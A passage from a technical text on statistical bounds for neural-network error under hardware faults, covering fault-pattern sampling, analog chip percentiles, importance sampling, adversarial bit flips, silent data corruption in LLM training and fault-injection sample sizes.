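The two kinds of fault also need different remedies. Suppose a random fault pattern has a 10% chance of making the network misclassify a certain image. With transient faults, a device can process the image three times and take the majority answer, which reduces the chance of a mistake to 2.8%. With persistent faults, a digital device would give the same answer all three times.

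Real hardware can vary in both ways at once. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) reports ten rounds of tests on each of five copies of an analog chip. Each chip's results had a standard deviation of less than 0.14% between rounds. The chips also differed from one another, which the study attributes to manufacturing.

### What the average allows

Markov's inequality gives the only general link between R and the error of individual devices. If a share s of the devices has an error of at least t, these devices contribute at least s · t to the average, so s can be at most R/t. For the network trained with bit errors, Proposition 1 and one million patterns gave R ≤ 10.8%, which still allows up to 21.6% of devices to have an error of 50% or more. The tightest bound for the same data, 7.5%, allows that share to be up to 15%, and the best bound from 50 patterns,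 17.3%, allows it to be almost 35%.

No tighter bound follows from R alone, because a fleet in which 21.6% of devices misclassify half of their inputs and the rest make no mistakes has an R of exactly 10.8%.

### Counting bad patterns

A tester who cares about single devices should therefore count them. Choose a tolerated error T, draw l fault patterns at random and count how many have a per-pattern error above T. If a share s of all devices is above T, the probability that none of the l patterns is above it is (1 − s)^l. Setting this equal to δ gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean result:

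s ≤ 1 − δ^(1/l).

If none of 50 patterns is above T, the limit at 99% confidence is 8.8%, the same figure that limited the guarantee for R in the rare-catastrophe example. If one of the 50 is above T, the exact binomial limit rises to 12.6%.

The tester can also set T after measuring, to the largest of the l per-pattern errors. The same limit applies, because the probability that all l draws miss the worst share s of devices is still (1 − s)^l. The table shows how many patterns a tester has to draw to be 99% confident that at least a given share of devices have errors no larger than the largest one measured.

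| Share of devices covered | Patterns |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
| 95% | 90 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 46,050 |

The results from the five analog chips show, with this confidence, only that at least about 40% of all chips would do no worse than the worst one tested. The ten rounds per chip don't raise this figure because they add no new chips.

### Correcting for the finite test set

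So far the count assumes that the tester knows r(w′) for each sampled pattern. In fact, the tester knows only the pattern's row average on n images, and a bad device can look acceptable on a lucky test set. The union bound takes care of this. If half of δ covers the images, shared equally among the l patterns, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

r(w′_i) ≤ row average i + √(ln(2l/δ)/(2n)) for all l patterns at once.

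The count uses the other half of δ, so the limit on the share becomes 1 − (δ/2)^(1/l). With 50 patterns and 10,000 images, the correction adds 2.1 percentage points to each device's error and raises the limit on the share from 8.8% to 10.1%. The Chernoff bound gives a smaller correction when the errors are low.

Stutz and colleagues published enough measurements to apply this to the network trained with bit errors. They did not list the 50 individual errors, but the average was 6.71% and the standard deviation was 0.11 percentage points. None of 50 values can lie more than seven standard deviations from their average, so the worst pattern had a measured error of at most about 7.5%. With the Chernoff correction, its true error was below 8.7%. So, with 99% confidence, at least 89.9% of devices have an error below 8.7%. Markov's inequality gives a much weaker guarantee from the same 50 patterns.

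The million-pattern test gives a much tighter limit on the share of very bad devices. The Hoeffding correction for one million patterns is 3.1 points, so a device with a true error of at least 50% must have had a measured error of at least 46.9%, which is 40 points above the average of 6.73%. Since the standard deviation is 0.15 points, at most 14 of the million patterns can have been that far from the average. With the remaining half of δ, the exact binomial limit for 14 in a million is 27 in a million, compared with 150,000 in a million from Markov's inequality.

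For the network with only the robust integer code, the spread is too large for this. With an average of 31.97% and a standard deviation of 6.35 points, the measured error could have been 50% or more for 11% of the patterns. The individual errors would show the actual share, so a published test should include at least the largest ones.

The extra runs of a crossed design are also worthwhile here, because the block design with 50 patterns tests each pattern on only 200 images. A device that misclassifies 6.7% of those images could have a true error of up to 17% after the same correction.

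### Percentiles and worst cases in analog chips

Research on compute-in-memory chips has examined the difference between average and individual devices in more depth than the literature on bit errors has. Such a chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and multiplies by applying a voltage and measuring the current. Conductances can't be set precisely, so every chip ends up with slightly different weights. Researchers usually test a network by simulating random deviations in its weights and reporting the average accuracy, which is 1 minus the error.

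Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, looked for the worst case instead. They assumed that the manufacturer checks and reprograms each memory device until no weight is off by more than 0.03, then searched within this limit for the combination of deviations with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient methods. They therefore used a measure based on the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class, and adjusted the weights step by step to worsen it. For comparison, they drew 100,000 random combinations and recorded the lowest accuracy.

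| Network and data set | Intact weights | Lowest of 100,000 random draws | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (photographs) | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the search took 20 minutes, compared with 90 hours for the random draws. Yan, Hu and Shi conclude that random sampling may not be an option for quality control and that manufacturers may have to test every chip.

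The two columns are consistent. After 100,000 draws, the counting argument shows with 99% confidence that at most 46 in a million random devices would score below 88.77% on the same images. The combination with 0% accuracy exists, but independent random deviations almost never produce it. In the worst LeNet, for instance, most weights either stayed the same or moved by nearly the full 0.03. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) put the probability of such a worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and consider it safe to ignore under natural conditions. It would matter if someone chose the deviations deliberately.

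They propose instead the k-th percentile accuracy, the accuracy that all but the worst k% of devices exceed. To estimate the first percentile, they simulate 10,000 devices, sort the accuracies and take the 100th lowest. At a level of variation where a normally trained LeNet had a first-percentile accuracy of 19.8%, training with ordinary random noise on the weights raised it to 66.0%, and training with noise whose largest positive values were capped raised it to 77.8%.

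The 100th lowest value is an estimate, and the true percentile is about as likely to lie below it as above. A tester who needs a guarantee has to use a lower value from the sorted list. The number of simulated devices below the true first percentile has a binomial distribution with expectation 100, and it is at least 78 with 99% probability. The 78th lowest accuracy is therefore a lower limit for the first percentile with 99% confidence. This order-statistic method works for any distribution, as does taking the worst of l patterns. In the published experiments, Yan and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±0.9 points, based on the central limit theorem.

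A percentile guarantee often requires no simulation beyond the draws already used to estimate the average. Tests of average accuracy reportedly usually use about 300 draws, and *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) reports an average over 200. With 200 draws, we could say with 99% confidence that at least 97.7% of devices are at least as accurate as the lowest draw, apart from the correction for the test set. The average alone doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any share of devices.

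A more recent summary, *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), warns that averages over 100,000 draws can seem to have converged while the draws still miss catastrophic failures. It also recommends the first percentile as a practical target, because the extreme cases may be extremely rare. The warning is right about the average but less convincing as an objection to random sampling itself. A large sample limits how common the missed failures can be, as long as the simulated variation matches that of the real devices.

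### Testing the device itself

A manufacturer with the finished chip can test it directly, without data from the fleet. The chip's faults are fixed, so its error is an ordinary error rate like the clean error, and 10,000 images give a range-only margin of 1.52 points. Suppose that 8.8% of devices exceed the tolerated error and the manufacturer rejects every device whose 99% upper limit is above that tolerated error. At most 1% of the bad devices are then likely to pass. If all the good devices pass, about one in a thousand devices sold will be bad.

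*RACE-AIMC* (2026) follows this approach for analog accelerators. It measures each available accelerator in advance, selects one and calculates a statistical guarantee for it, for example that at most 10% of the answers it commits to are wrong. In operation, the selected accelerator needs only one run and one comparison per input.

The guarantee holds only for the conditions of the test, because a chip that passed at one voltage may fail at a lower one. Stutz and colleagues raise a related objection to training a network for one chip's known faults. The manufacturer would have to map the failing cells again for every voltage, memory array and chip, and the resulting networks do not work well with fault patterns they were not trained on. Measuring a chip's error rate takes less effort than mapping its faults, but it also requires a separate test for every chip.

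### From errors per input to failures per hour

R has no unit of time, whereas safety requirements usually limit failures per hour. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour from random hardware faults for the functions with the strictest requirements. To compare a fault-injection test with such a target, we need to know how often faults occur:

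dangerous failures per hour = faults per hour × probability that a fault causes a dangerous failure.

Suppose a device's supply voltage dips once every 10,000 hours on average. Each dip flips a random 1% of the stored bits, and the network runs with the damaged weights until the device reloads them. Even without faults, a network with a clean error of 5.42% makes almost 2,000 mistakes per hour at ten images per second. The rest of the system has to tolerate individual mistakes, so a single misclassification cannot count as a dangerous failure. In this example, a dip is dangerous if it raises the network's error to 50% or more.

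For the network trained with bit errors, at most 27 in a million patterns do this. The rate of dangerous failures is therefore at most 10⁻⁴ × 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is below the target. If the dips came every 1,000 hours, the limit would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is above it. The test does not measure how often dips occur, so that rate has to come from measurements of the hardware.

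This formula does not apply to persistent low-voltage faults, because they are present from the first hour. Out of a million such devices, up to 27 would always have an error of at least 50%.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

The counting argument also shows how much testing a small failure probability q requires. The probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n, or approximately exp(−qn) when q is small. Setting this equal to δ gives

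n ≈ ln(1/δ)/q,

which is 4.6/q at 99% confidence. A tester who sees one failure needs about 6.6/q trials to claim the same limit.

In the example with a dip every 10,000 hours, the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows at most one dangerous pattern in 10,000. About 46,000 failure-free patterns would show that the device meets this limit. Testing the complete device in operation, without separating the two factors, would take 4.6 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or more than 52,000 years on a single device. Separating the factors helps so much because neither is extremely small, and the tester can measure the fraction of dangerous patterns without waiting for real faults.

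Without such a shortcut, testing for very rare failures can take centuries, as Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. On average, one test unit would run for 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 units running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. To demonstrate the requirement with 99% confidence, the 10,000 units would have to run for about 526 years without a failure.

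They also converted the requirement into a failure probability per input, q. A system that processes K inputs per hour for t hours fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^(Kt) if the inputs fail independently. At ten inputs per second, q has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the test would need 1.7 × 10¹⁵ failure-free inputs. A test on 10,000 labelled images, with a fresh fault pattern for each, would establish only that q is below 0.046%, even if there were no failures. The conversion is also unreliable for persistent faults, because a device with a bad fault pattern fails repeatedly, which makes its failures far from independent.

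Faster tests help only some systems. If a system processes one input per day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure would take an expected 1.32 years of testing to appear. A flight control system processes at least ten inputs per second, and its designers cannot slow it down. Repairing a program after each failure and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem either. For six programs from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

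Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining several components that fail independently. If three units each fail with probability 10⁻⁶, a majority vote among them fails with probability about 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical faults in separate hardware but not for programs. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on one million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

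Copies of a neural network also tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, even if their chips have independent faults, because the same inputs are difficult for all copies. The probability that two random chips both misclassify a random image is the average of q(x, y)², which equals R² plus the variance of q(x, y). For the network trained with bit errors, that variance is at least 0.040. The probability is therefore at least 4.5%, ten times the 0.45% it would be if the chips' mistakes were independent.

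Others have reached similar conclusions about software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 analysis by Littlewood and Strigini of the limits on what can be shown for software that needs ultra-high dependability. It also notes that IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way.

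### Importance sampling

All these calculations assume that failures occur at their natural rate, but a simulation can make them more frequent. Importance sampling does this by drawing fault patterns from a different distribution, then corrects for the change by adjusting how much each failure counts. If f(w′) is the probability of a pattern under the real fault model and g(w′) its probability in the simulation, each failure counts f(w′)/g(w′) instead of 1. The average over all simulated patterns, with non-failures counted as 0, has an expected value equal to the true failure probability, as long as g is positive for every failing pattern that can occur under the real fault model.

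Suppose a network fails exactly when three particular bits all flip. At p = 1%, this happens with probability 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling takes about 100 million patterns to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%. The tester could instead flip each of these three bits with probability 1/2 and leave all others at 1%. On average, one pattern in eight then causes a failure. The tester weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, and 700 patterns give the same precision.

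This works because the tester knows which bits matter. Flipping all bits more often would not work, even if the rate rose only slightly. With 44 million stored bits, raising the simulated bit error rate from 1% to 1.1% gives the logarithm of an error pattern's weight a standard deviation of about 67. The patterns' weights then differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, and a few patterns determine the estimate.

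Incomplete knowledge of which bits cause failure is more dangerous, because the results don't reveal it. If a second set of three bits also causes failure, the true probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The simulation with 700 patterns has a 0.07% chance of including a failure from the second set alone, so its estimate will probably be 10⁻⁶ with a small standard error.

A guarantee has to cover such failures wherever they may occur. Patterns in which none of the three chosen bits flips have a weight of (0.99/0.5)³ ≈ 7.8. So if the tester sees no failures and has no proof of where they can occur, the upper limit on the failure probability is 7.8 times what it would be after the same number of ordinary patterns. Importance sampling needs far fewer patterns to estimate rare failures, but it tightens a guarantee only if the tester can show that every failing pattern has a small weight.

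The weights also depend on the fault model being right. If the real bit error rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the probability that the three bits flip together is a third higher than calculated. The method is harder to justify for inputs, because nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph. A tester can collect difficult images, but cannot calculate the weights needed to convert the error rate on those images into the error rate on ordinary ones.

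## When do the bound's assumptions fail in practice?

Stutz and colleagues tested their networks with both simulated faults and faults recorded on real chips. One chip had errors in about 0.5% of its bits, and the network with only the robust integer code misclassified 80.49% of the images with these errors. With simulated faults at the same rate, it misclassified 11.28%. Running more simulations could not have closed this gap, because the simulated fault patterns came from a different distribution than the real ones.

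### What the bound assumes

The guarantee for R requires three conditions:

1. The test inputs are independent draws from the distribution that the network will face in use.
2. The fault patterns are independent draws from the distribution of faults in the devices that will run the network, and they are also independent of the inputs.
3. Nobody has used the test inputs or the fault patterns to train or choose the network.

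The bound still holds if the bits within a pattern depend on one another, for example when whole columns of the memory fail, as long as the tester's patterns have the same kind of dependence.

If the tester samples inputs or faults from the wrong distribution, R̂ still converges as the number of samples grows, but to the expected error under that distribution. The margin does not cover the difference between that error and the error in use.

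### Faults that line up in columns

The random bit error model spreads errors evenly over the memory. Of the three chips that Stutz and colleagues used, only chip 1 roughly fits this description. On chips 2 and 3, the errors line up along columns, and most of them turn a 0 into a 1.

The table compares errors on the chips with errors under uniform flips at the nearest published rate. The last column is for a network trained with weight clipping and a bit error rate of 1.5%, instead of the 2% in the running example.

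| Chip and its bit error rate | Uniform rate | Robust integer code only, uniform / chip | With weight clipping, uniform / chip | With clipping and bit errors in training, uniform / chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, 0.86% | 1% | 32.05% / 23.57% | 7.18% / 7.17% | 7.02% / 7.04% |
| Chip 1, 2.7% | 2.5% | 89.01% / 89.84% | 9.56% / 10.50% | 8.51% / 9.37% |
| Chip 2, 0.14% | 0.1% | 5.54% / 6.00% | 5.90% / 5.98% | 5.95% / 6.00% |
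| Chip 2, 1% | 1% | 32.05% / 74.00% | 7.18% / 10.02% | 7.02% / 9.00% |
| Chip 3, 0.5% | 0.5% | 11.28% / 80.49% | 6.53% / 11.88% | 6.50% / 12.44% |

The model predicts the results well on chip 1 and on chip 2 at the higher voltage, but fails badly on chip 3. Even for the network trained with bit errors, whose clean error is 5.62%, chip 3's faults add 6.8 points of error, while uniform flips add only 0.9. Training with uniform bit errors did not help on this chip, where the network with clipping alone did slightly better.

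The appendix gives chip 3's bit error rate as 0.597% instead of 0.5%. The higher rate cannot explain the difference, because the network with only the robust integer code has an error of just 32.05% even under uniform bit flips at a rate of 1%.

The damage from a failed column depends on which bit of the weights it holds. The maps of chips 2 and 3 have 8,192 rows of 128 bits, about a million bits in all, so the network's 44 million stored bits fill such a map about 42 times. Each row holds 16 weights, so each column holds the same bit of every sixteenth weight. If one whole column fails, only 0.78% of the stored bits flip. But if that column holds highest bits, about 344,000 weights have their highest bit flipped, whereas uniform errors at the same rate would flip only about 43,000 highest bits. If the column holds lowest bits, the damage is negligible.

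The direction of the flips may also contribute to the worse results on chips 2 and 3. On chip 3, about five times as many 0s turned into 1s as the reverse, whereas the model treats both as equally likely. In the unsigned integer code that these networks use, turning a 0 into a 1 always raises the weight. When a layer adds up thousands of weighted inputs, errors in the same direction can accumulate instead of partly cancelling as errors in random directions do. Stutz and colleagues attribute the worse results to the columns, but their experiments do not separate the effect of the columns from that of flip direction.

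Simulating more patterns cannot reveal the problem. Under uniform flips at p = 0.5%, a column of 8,192 cells has 41 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4. A column in which half the cells fail would be more than 600 standard deviations above the average, so even a trillion simulated patterns would not include one. The simulations would give similar results, all of them wrong for the chip. Even with the published 56-point margin for 50 patterns, the limit on R would be 67.6%, well below the error on chip 3.

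To fix this, the tester has to sample the right distribution. If a tenth of a manufacturer's chips resembled chip 3 and the rest followed the uniform model, the expected robust error at p = 0.5% would be 18.2% for the network with only the robust integer code and 7.1% for the one trained with bit errors. The real share of chips like chip 3 can't be inferred from the three published chips, because Stutz and colleagues picked chip 2 for its difficult pattern.

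A manufacturer could also change the hardware to fit the error model. If each device stored its bits in its own random order, a failed memory column would affect random bits of random weights. The positions of the errors would then be uniform, but the bit error rate and the direction of the flips could still differ between chips.

### One chip is one draw

To vary the fault patterns, Stutz and colleagues shifted the weights in the chip's memory by various offsets and averaged the results. Each offset moves the faults to different weights, but the faulty cells and columns stay the same. The average over offsets therefore estimates the error of this one chip when the weights are placed at random. It contains no information about how other chips differ.

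Suppose a tester tries 100 offsets on each of three randomly chosen chips. Treating the 300 results as independent draws would give a range-only margin of 8.8 points for the fault patterns at 99% confidence. But only the three chips are independent draws, so the correct margin is 88 points. Measuring each chip at several voltages doesn't increase the number of independent draws either, because the cells that fail at one voltage generally fail at lower ones too.

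The chips also depart from the model because many faulty cells evidently fail at some accesses and work at others. Stutz and colleagues assume that a faulty cell fails at every access, and they describe most of the errors as persistent. But in their own table of measured rates, only 7% to 45% of the errors are persistent, so these chips have both persistent and transient faults.

This mixture hardly affects the bound on the average. Each of the nl runs now has its own additional random draw, which decides which of the unreliable cells fail this time. One such draw can change only one entry of the table and so moves R̂ by at most 1/(nl). If these draws are independent, McDiarmid's inequality gives the margin

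√(ln(1/δ)/2 · (1/n + 1/l + 1/(nl))).

With 10,000 images and 50 patterns, the new term is about a ten-thousandth of the sum of the other two. But a single device's error rate is now an average over time, and the device may give different outputs for the same image.

The bit error rate p can also be wrong if the chip runs at a lower voltage than the tester assumed. Raising p from 1% to 1.5% increases the simulated error from 32.05% to 68.65% for the network with only the robust integer code, and from 6.71% to 7.13% for the running example's network, which was trained with bit errors. The average measured error rises steadily with p, so a tester who is unsure of the rate can use the highest plausible one.

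### Thirty networks and one test set

Stutz and colleagues published results for 30 networks with 8-bit weights on CIFAR-10, all measured on the same 50 simulated patterns and the same test images. The running example trained with bit errors has the lowest error of the 30 at p = 1%.

A tester who picks the network with the lowest measured error tends to pick one that happened to do well on these images and patterns. If 30 equally good networks had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the lowest result would be about 0.5 points too low on average. The effect is probably smaller here because all the networks are tested on the same images and patterns, so they share much of their measurement error.

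The union bound covers this kind of selection. To make the bound hold for all M networks at once, the tester gives each a failure probability of δ/M, which replaces ln(1/δ) in the margin with ln(M/δ). For M = 30 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to 8.0. The margin from McDiarmid's inequality then rises from 1.5 to 2.0 points with one million patterns, and from 21.5 to 28.4 points with 50 patterns. The Chernoff limit for the running example rises from 7.5% to 7.8%.

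These limits hold no matter which network the tester picks or why, even when the networks share test data. Covering all 30 networks at each of the eight published bit error rates would raise the margin for a million patterns only to 2.3 points.

However, all 30 networks must exist before anyone sees the results. If a developer measures one network, adjusts the training and measures again, the later networks depend on the earlier results. The union bound then has to include every network the developer could have ended up with. If the developer follows a fixed plan for what to try next and learns from each test only whether the new network beats the best one so far, there are up to 2³⁰ possible final networks after 30 tests, and the million-pattern margin is 3.6 points. If the developer sees each error rate to two decimal places, each test has about 10,000 possible results, and the margin grows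 to 11.9 points.

Fresh data avoids this growth. A developer could use 5,000 of the images to choose a network, over any number of rounds, and keep the other 5,000 for a single final test. The margin is then 2.15 points with one million patterns. If the networks are fixed in advance and there are fewer than about 100, a union bound over the full test set is tighter. New fault patterns are easier to get than new images, because a simulator can draw as many as necessary, but someone has to collect and label images.

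If a network is trained on the fault patterns used to test it, its error must be measured again on new patterns. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with one fixed fault pattern at p = 2.5%. Its error was 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns at the same rate. Training had adapted millions of weights to the fixed pattern, so a union bound over all the networks it could have produced would be too loose to be useful.

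A network trained on the recorded faults of chip 1 failed in a similar way. At the voltage used in training, about 0.39% of the bits were persistently wrong and the network's error was 5.77%. At a lower voltage on the same chip, 1.22% of the bits were persistently wrong and the error was 67.87%.

### Flips that an attacker chooses

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip breaks the assumption that patterns are drawn at random. The damage then depends little on the number of flips. The network in the running example, trained with bit errors, has an error below 7% after about 440,000 random flips. Even without clipping or bit errors in training, its error is only 4.60% after about 4,400 random flips (p = 0.01%).

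Stutz and colleagues measured how much damage far fewer chosen flips can do. The table gives the worst result from 80 attempts on each network, including a network that they trained with chosen flips.

| Network | Up to 160 chosen flips | Up to 320 | Up to 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust integer code only | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| With weight clipping | 20.48% | 60.76% | 83.93% |
| With clipping and random bit errors in training | 14.66% | 33.86% | 80.36% |
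| With clipping and chosen bit errors in training | 15.20% | 26.22% | 77.43% |

Methods developed against random faults also clearly reduce the error under attack, but it remains far above the error under random faults. With 640 chosen flips, every network in the table is wrong on more than three quarters of the images.

Random sampling would almost never find such patterns, just as it would almost never find the worst cases in analog chips. At p = 1%, the chance that 320 particular bits all flip is 10⁻⁶⁴⁰.

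The attack results are only lower limits on the worst-case error, because a better attack might do more damage. With an older attack from other researchers, 320 flips raised the error of the network with weight clipping to 24.96%, compared with 60.76% in the table. Ruling out greater damage requires a worst-case certificate.

An attacker who lowers the supply voltage does not choose where the faults occur, so the random model may still apply, but at a higher bit error rate than the tester planned for. At p = 2.5%, the running example, trained with bit errors, has an error of 8.02%, compared with 89.01% for the network with only the robust integer code.

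### Inputs that differ from the test set

Even if the fault model is perfect, the inputs in use can also differ from the test inputs. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of test images in each of its ten classes, but a camera in a harbour would record mostly ships. If only the shares of the classes change, the tester can measure the error for each class and weight the results by the new shares. But each class has only 1,000 test images, so a range-only margin that covers all ten classes at once is 5.9 points even with one million patterns.

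Entirely new kinds of input are harder to deal with. Suppose a share π of the inputs in use is unlike anything in the test set, such as photographs taken in fog, and the rest follow the test distribution. The network might get every new input wrong, so the error in use is at most

(1 − π) · R + π.

If R is below 7.5% and π is 5%, the limit is 12.1%. The value of π has to come from observations of the inputs in use, because the test results do not determine it.

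The inputs also have to be independent. Ten thousand frames from 100 short videos are not, even if they are nearly the right kind of images, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the videos are independent and of equal length, each video provides one independent average, and the margin for the inputs is 15.2 percentage points instead of 1.52.

Batch normalization can create a similar dependence. It rescales intermediate results using averages over many images, which the network normally stores during training but can also recompute from each batch of test images. In an experiment by Stutz and colleagues at p = 0.5%, recomputing them reduced the error of an unclipped network from 52.52% to 9.63%. The answer for one image then depends on the others in its batch, so 10,000 images in batches of 100 provide only 100 independent units, and the margin is again 15.2 points. The reduction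 in error also depends on the device processing similar batches in use.

Finally, faults and inputs may have a common cause. Heat could make more memory cells fail and also blur a camera's images. Suppose a network fails only when a harmful fault pattern coincides with a blurred image, and each occurs 10% of the time. The error rate is 1% if they are independent but 10% if they always occur together. A crossed design would measure 1% in both cases because it pairs every pattern with every image.

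### Faults outside the weights

The same on-chip memory may hold the input image and the activations, which are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In the extended version of their study, Stutz and colleagues also flipped bits in each image once, before the network processed it, and in the activations after every block of layers. All three networks in the table use weight clipping by layer.

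| Bit errors in training | Clean error | 1% of weight bits | 0.5% of input bits | 0.5% of activation bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96% | 7.04% | 22.80% | 21.58% |
| In weights | 4.62% | 6.36% | 22.40% | 19.83% |
| In weights, inputs and activations | 9.16% | 11.09% | 13.80% | 13.51% |

An image has 24,576 bits, so a bit error rate of 0.5% flips only about 123 of them. These flips do much more damage than hundreds of thousands of flips in the weights, and training with weight faults gives hardly any protection against them. Training with all three kinds of fault helps, but it nearly doubles the error when there are no faults.

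A guarantee based on weight faults alone would be far too optimistic for a chip that runs its entire memory at low voltage. To extend the theorem to faults in inputs and activations, the tester only has to include them in the fault patterns and measure R̂ again. Alternatively, the chip can keep inputs and activations in a separate memory at a safe voltage, which Stutz and colleagues consider a potentially undesirable design.

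### Silent data corruption in language models

Processors can produce errors even at their normal voltage. In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong result without any error signal. Recent research has studied this problem mainly in training large language models, which uses many processors for a long time.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence closest to real operation in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider's automated checks had removed from production. To isolate the effect of the faults, they made the computations deterministic and kept the two kinds of machine synchronized. The disturbances in individual computations and in the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, were relatively small in most cases. Even so, some training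 runs ended with different weights, and some had sudden spikes in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

The effects also varied from machine to machine, which contradicts a model in which every device has the same fault rate. Estimating an average over a fleet requires a random sample of machines, but the machines in this study came from those that the provider's checks had already caught. Machines with rarer or subtler faults may still be in use.

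These faults occur in the computation, so no pattern of flipped weight bits describes them directly. They also act before the weights reach their final values. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied intermittent faults under controlled conditions in LLaMA-family models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused only short spikes in the loss, while others left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. Some also produced undefined values that spread through later calculations. They propose checking for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears.

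Training steps are not independent trials, because an error in one step can affect later ones. In the fault-injection experiments of *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors faded as training continued, while others biased later updates and caused lasting damage, so an error's initial size is a poor guide to the harm it does. To estimate the average effect of faults on training, a tester must therefore count each complete run as one trial, rather than treat a million steps of one run as a million independent fault patterns. A complete run takes far more computation than simulating a chip.

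A bound from fresh test data applies to a trained model even if faults occurred during training, because the model's weights are fixed once training ends. But the bound does not apply to a second run with the same data and settings, since faults may have led that run to different weights.

Silent faults during the test itself can change the recorded outcomes. If at most a fraction η of the entries in the table are wrong, R̂ is off by at most η, so the tester can add η to the margin. The tester can estimate η by repeating part of the test on a different machine, as long as the two machines do not produce the same wrong entries.

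When a language model runs on faulty memory, the bound applies to scores for whole answers, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. It does not apply to scores for tokens, the short pieces of text that the model generates one after another, because each token depends on the earlier ones and one wrong token can cause errors in the rest. Suppose a tester collects 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, with a new fault pattern for each prompt. The margin for the share of wrong answers is 6.8 points. Treating the 500,000 tokens as independent trials would give a margin of 0.2 points, which is far too small.

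The error rates from the small CIFAR-10 classifier do not carry over to such models, or even to other image classifiers. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Stutz and colleagues found that flipping 0.001% of the bits raised the error of a normally trained network by more than 7 points. R̂ therefore has to come from a test of the network in question.

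## How do other methods of assessing weight faults compare?

Engineers also assess weight faults without estimating R from a test set. Statistical fault injection usually damages one bit at a time and estimates how often the output changes. PAC-Bayes bounds use the training data to put an upper limit on the expected error of a network with random weights. Worst-case certificates prove that no fault within a given limit can change a prediction. Of these, only a PAC-Bayes bound can limit R at a bit error rate of 1%, but it would almost certainly be too loose to be useful for the networks in the running example.

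### The sample-size formula

A fault-injection campaign starts from a list of all the faults that the engineers consider possible, for example every single bit that could flip. Testing the whole list usually takes too long, so they test a random part of it. Leveugle and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Statistical Fault Injection* that published studies did this without quantifying the confidence in their results. They proposed a formula for the number of faults to inject:

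l = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · c · (1 − c))).

Here N is the number of possible faults and l is the number that the engineers inject. The margin of error is e, so e = 0.01 means one percentage point in either direction. The constant t is set by the normal distribution and the confidence level, and is 2.58 for 99% confidence. The share of faults expected to be critical, meaning they change the network's output, is c. The literature uses n for l and p for c, but here n and p already stand for the number of test examples and the bit error rate.

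The formula follows from the variance of a sample drawn without repetition. If a share c of all N faults is critical, the share among l random ones has variance

c(1 − c)/l · (N − l)/(N − 1).

The second factor shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the complete list. Setting e equal to t standard deviations and solving for l gives the formula. Since c is unknown in advance, the usual choice is c = 0.5, which maximizes c(1 − c) and therefore l.

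For one million possible faults, a margin of one point and 99% confidence, t²c(1 − c) is 6.6564 × 0.25 = 1.6641 and e²(N − 1) is almost exactly 100. The result is

l = 1,000,000 / (1 + 100/1.6641) ≈ 16,369.

A longer list of faults hardly changes the required sample size, which never exceeds 16,641 for this margin and confidence. Sampling saves little when the list is short and the margin is narrow. With 50,000 faults and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 48,542.

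### Why the share of critical faults differs from R

A campaign of this kind works like measuring R̂ with single faults as the fault patterns. But R at p = 1% concerns patterns with about 440,000 flips, and the effect of one flip does not determine the effect of many.

In the running example, the effects of individual flips do not simply add up. For the network with only the robust integer code, random flips at p = 0.5% raise the error by 7.0 points. Doubling the number of flips raises it by 27.7 points, about four times as much.

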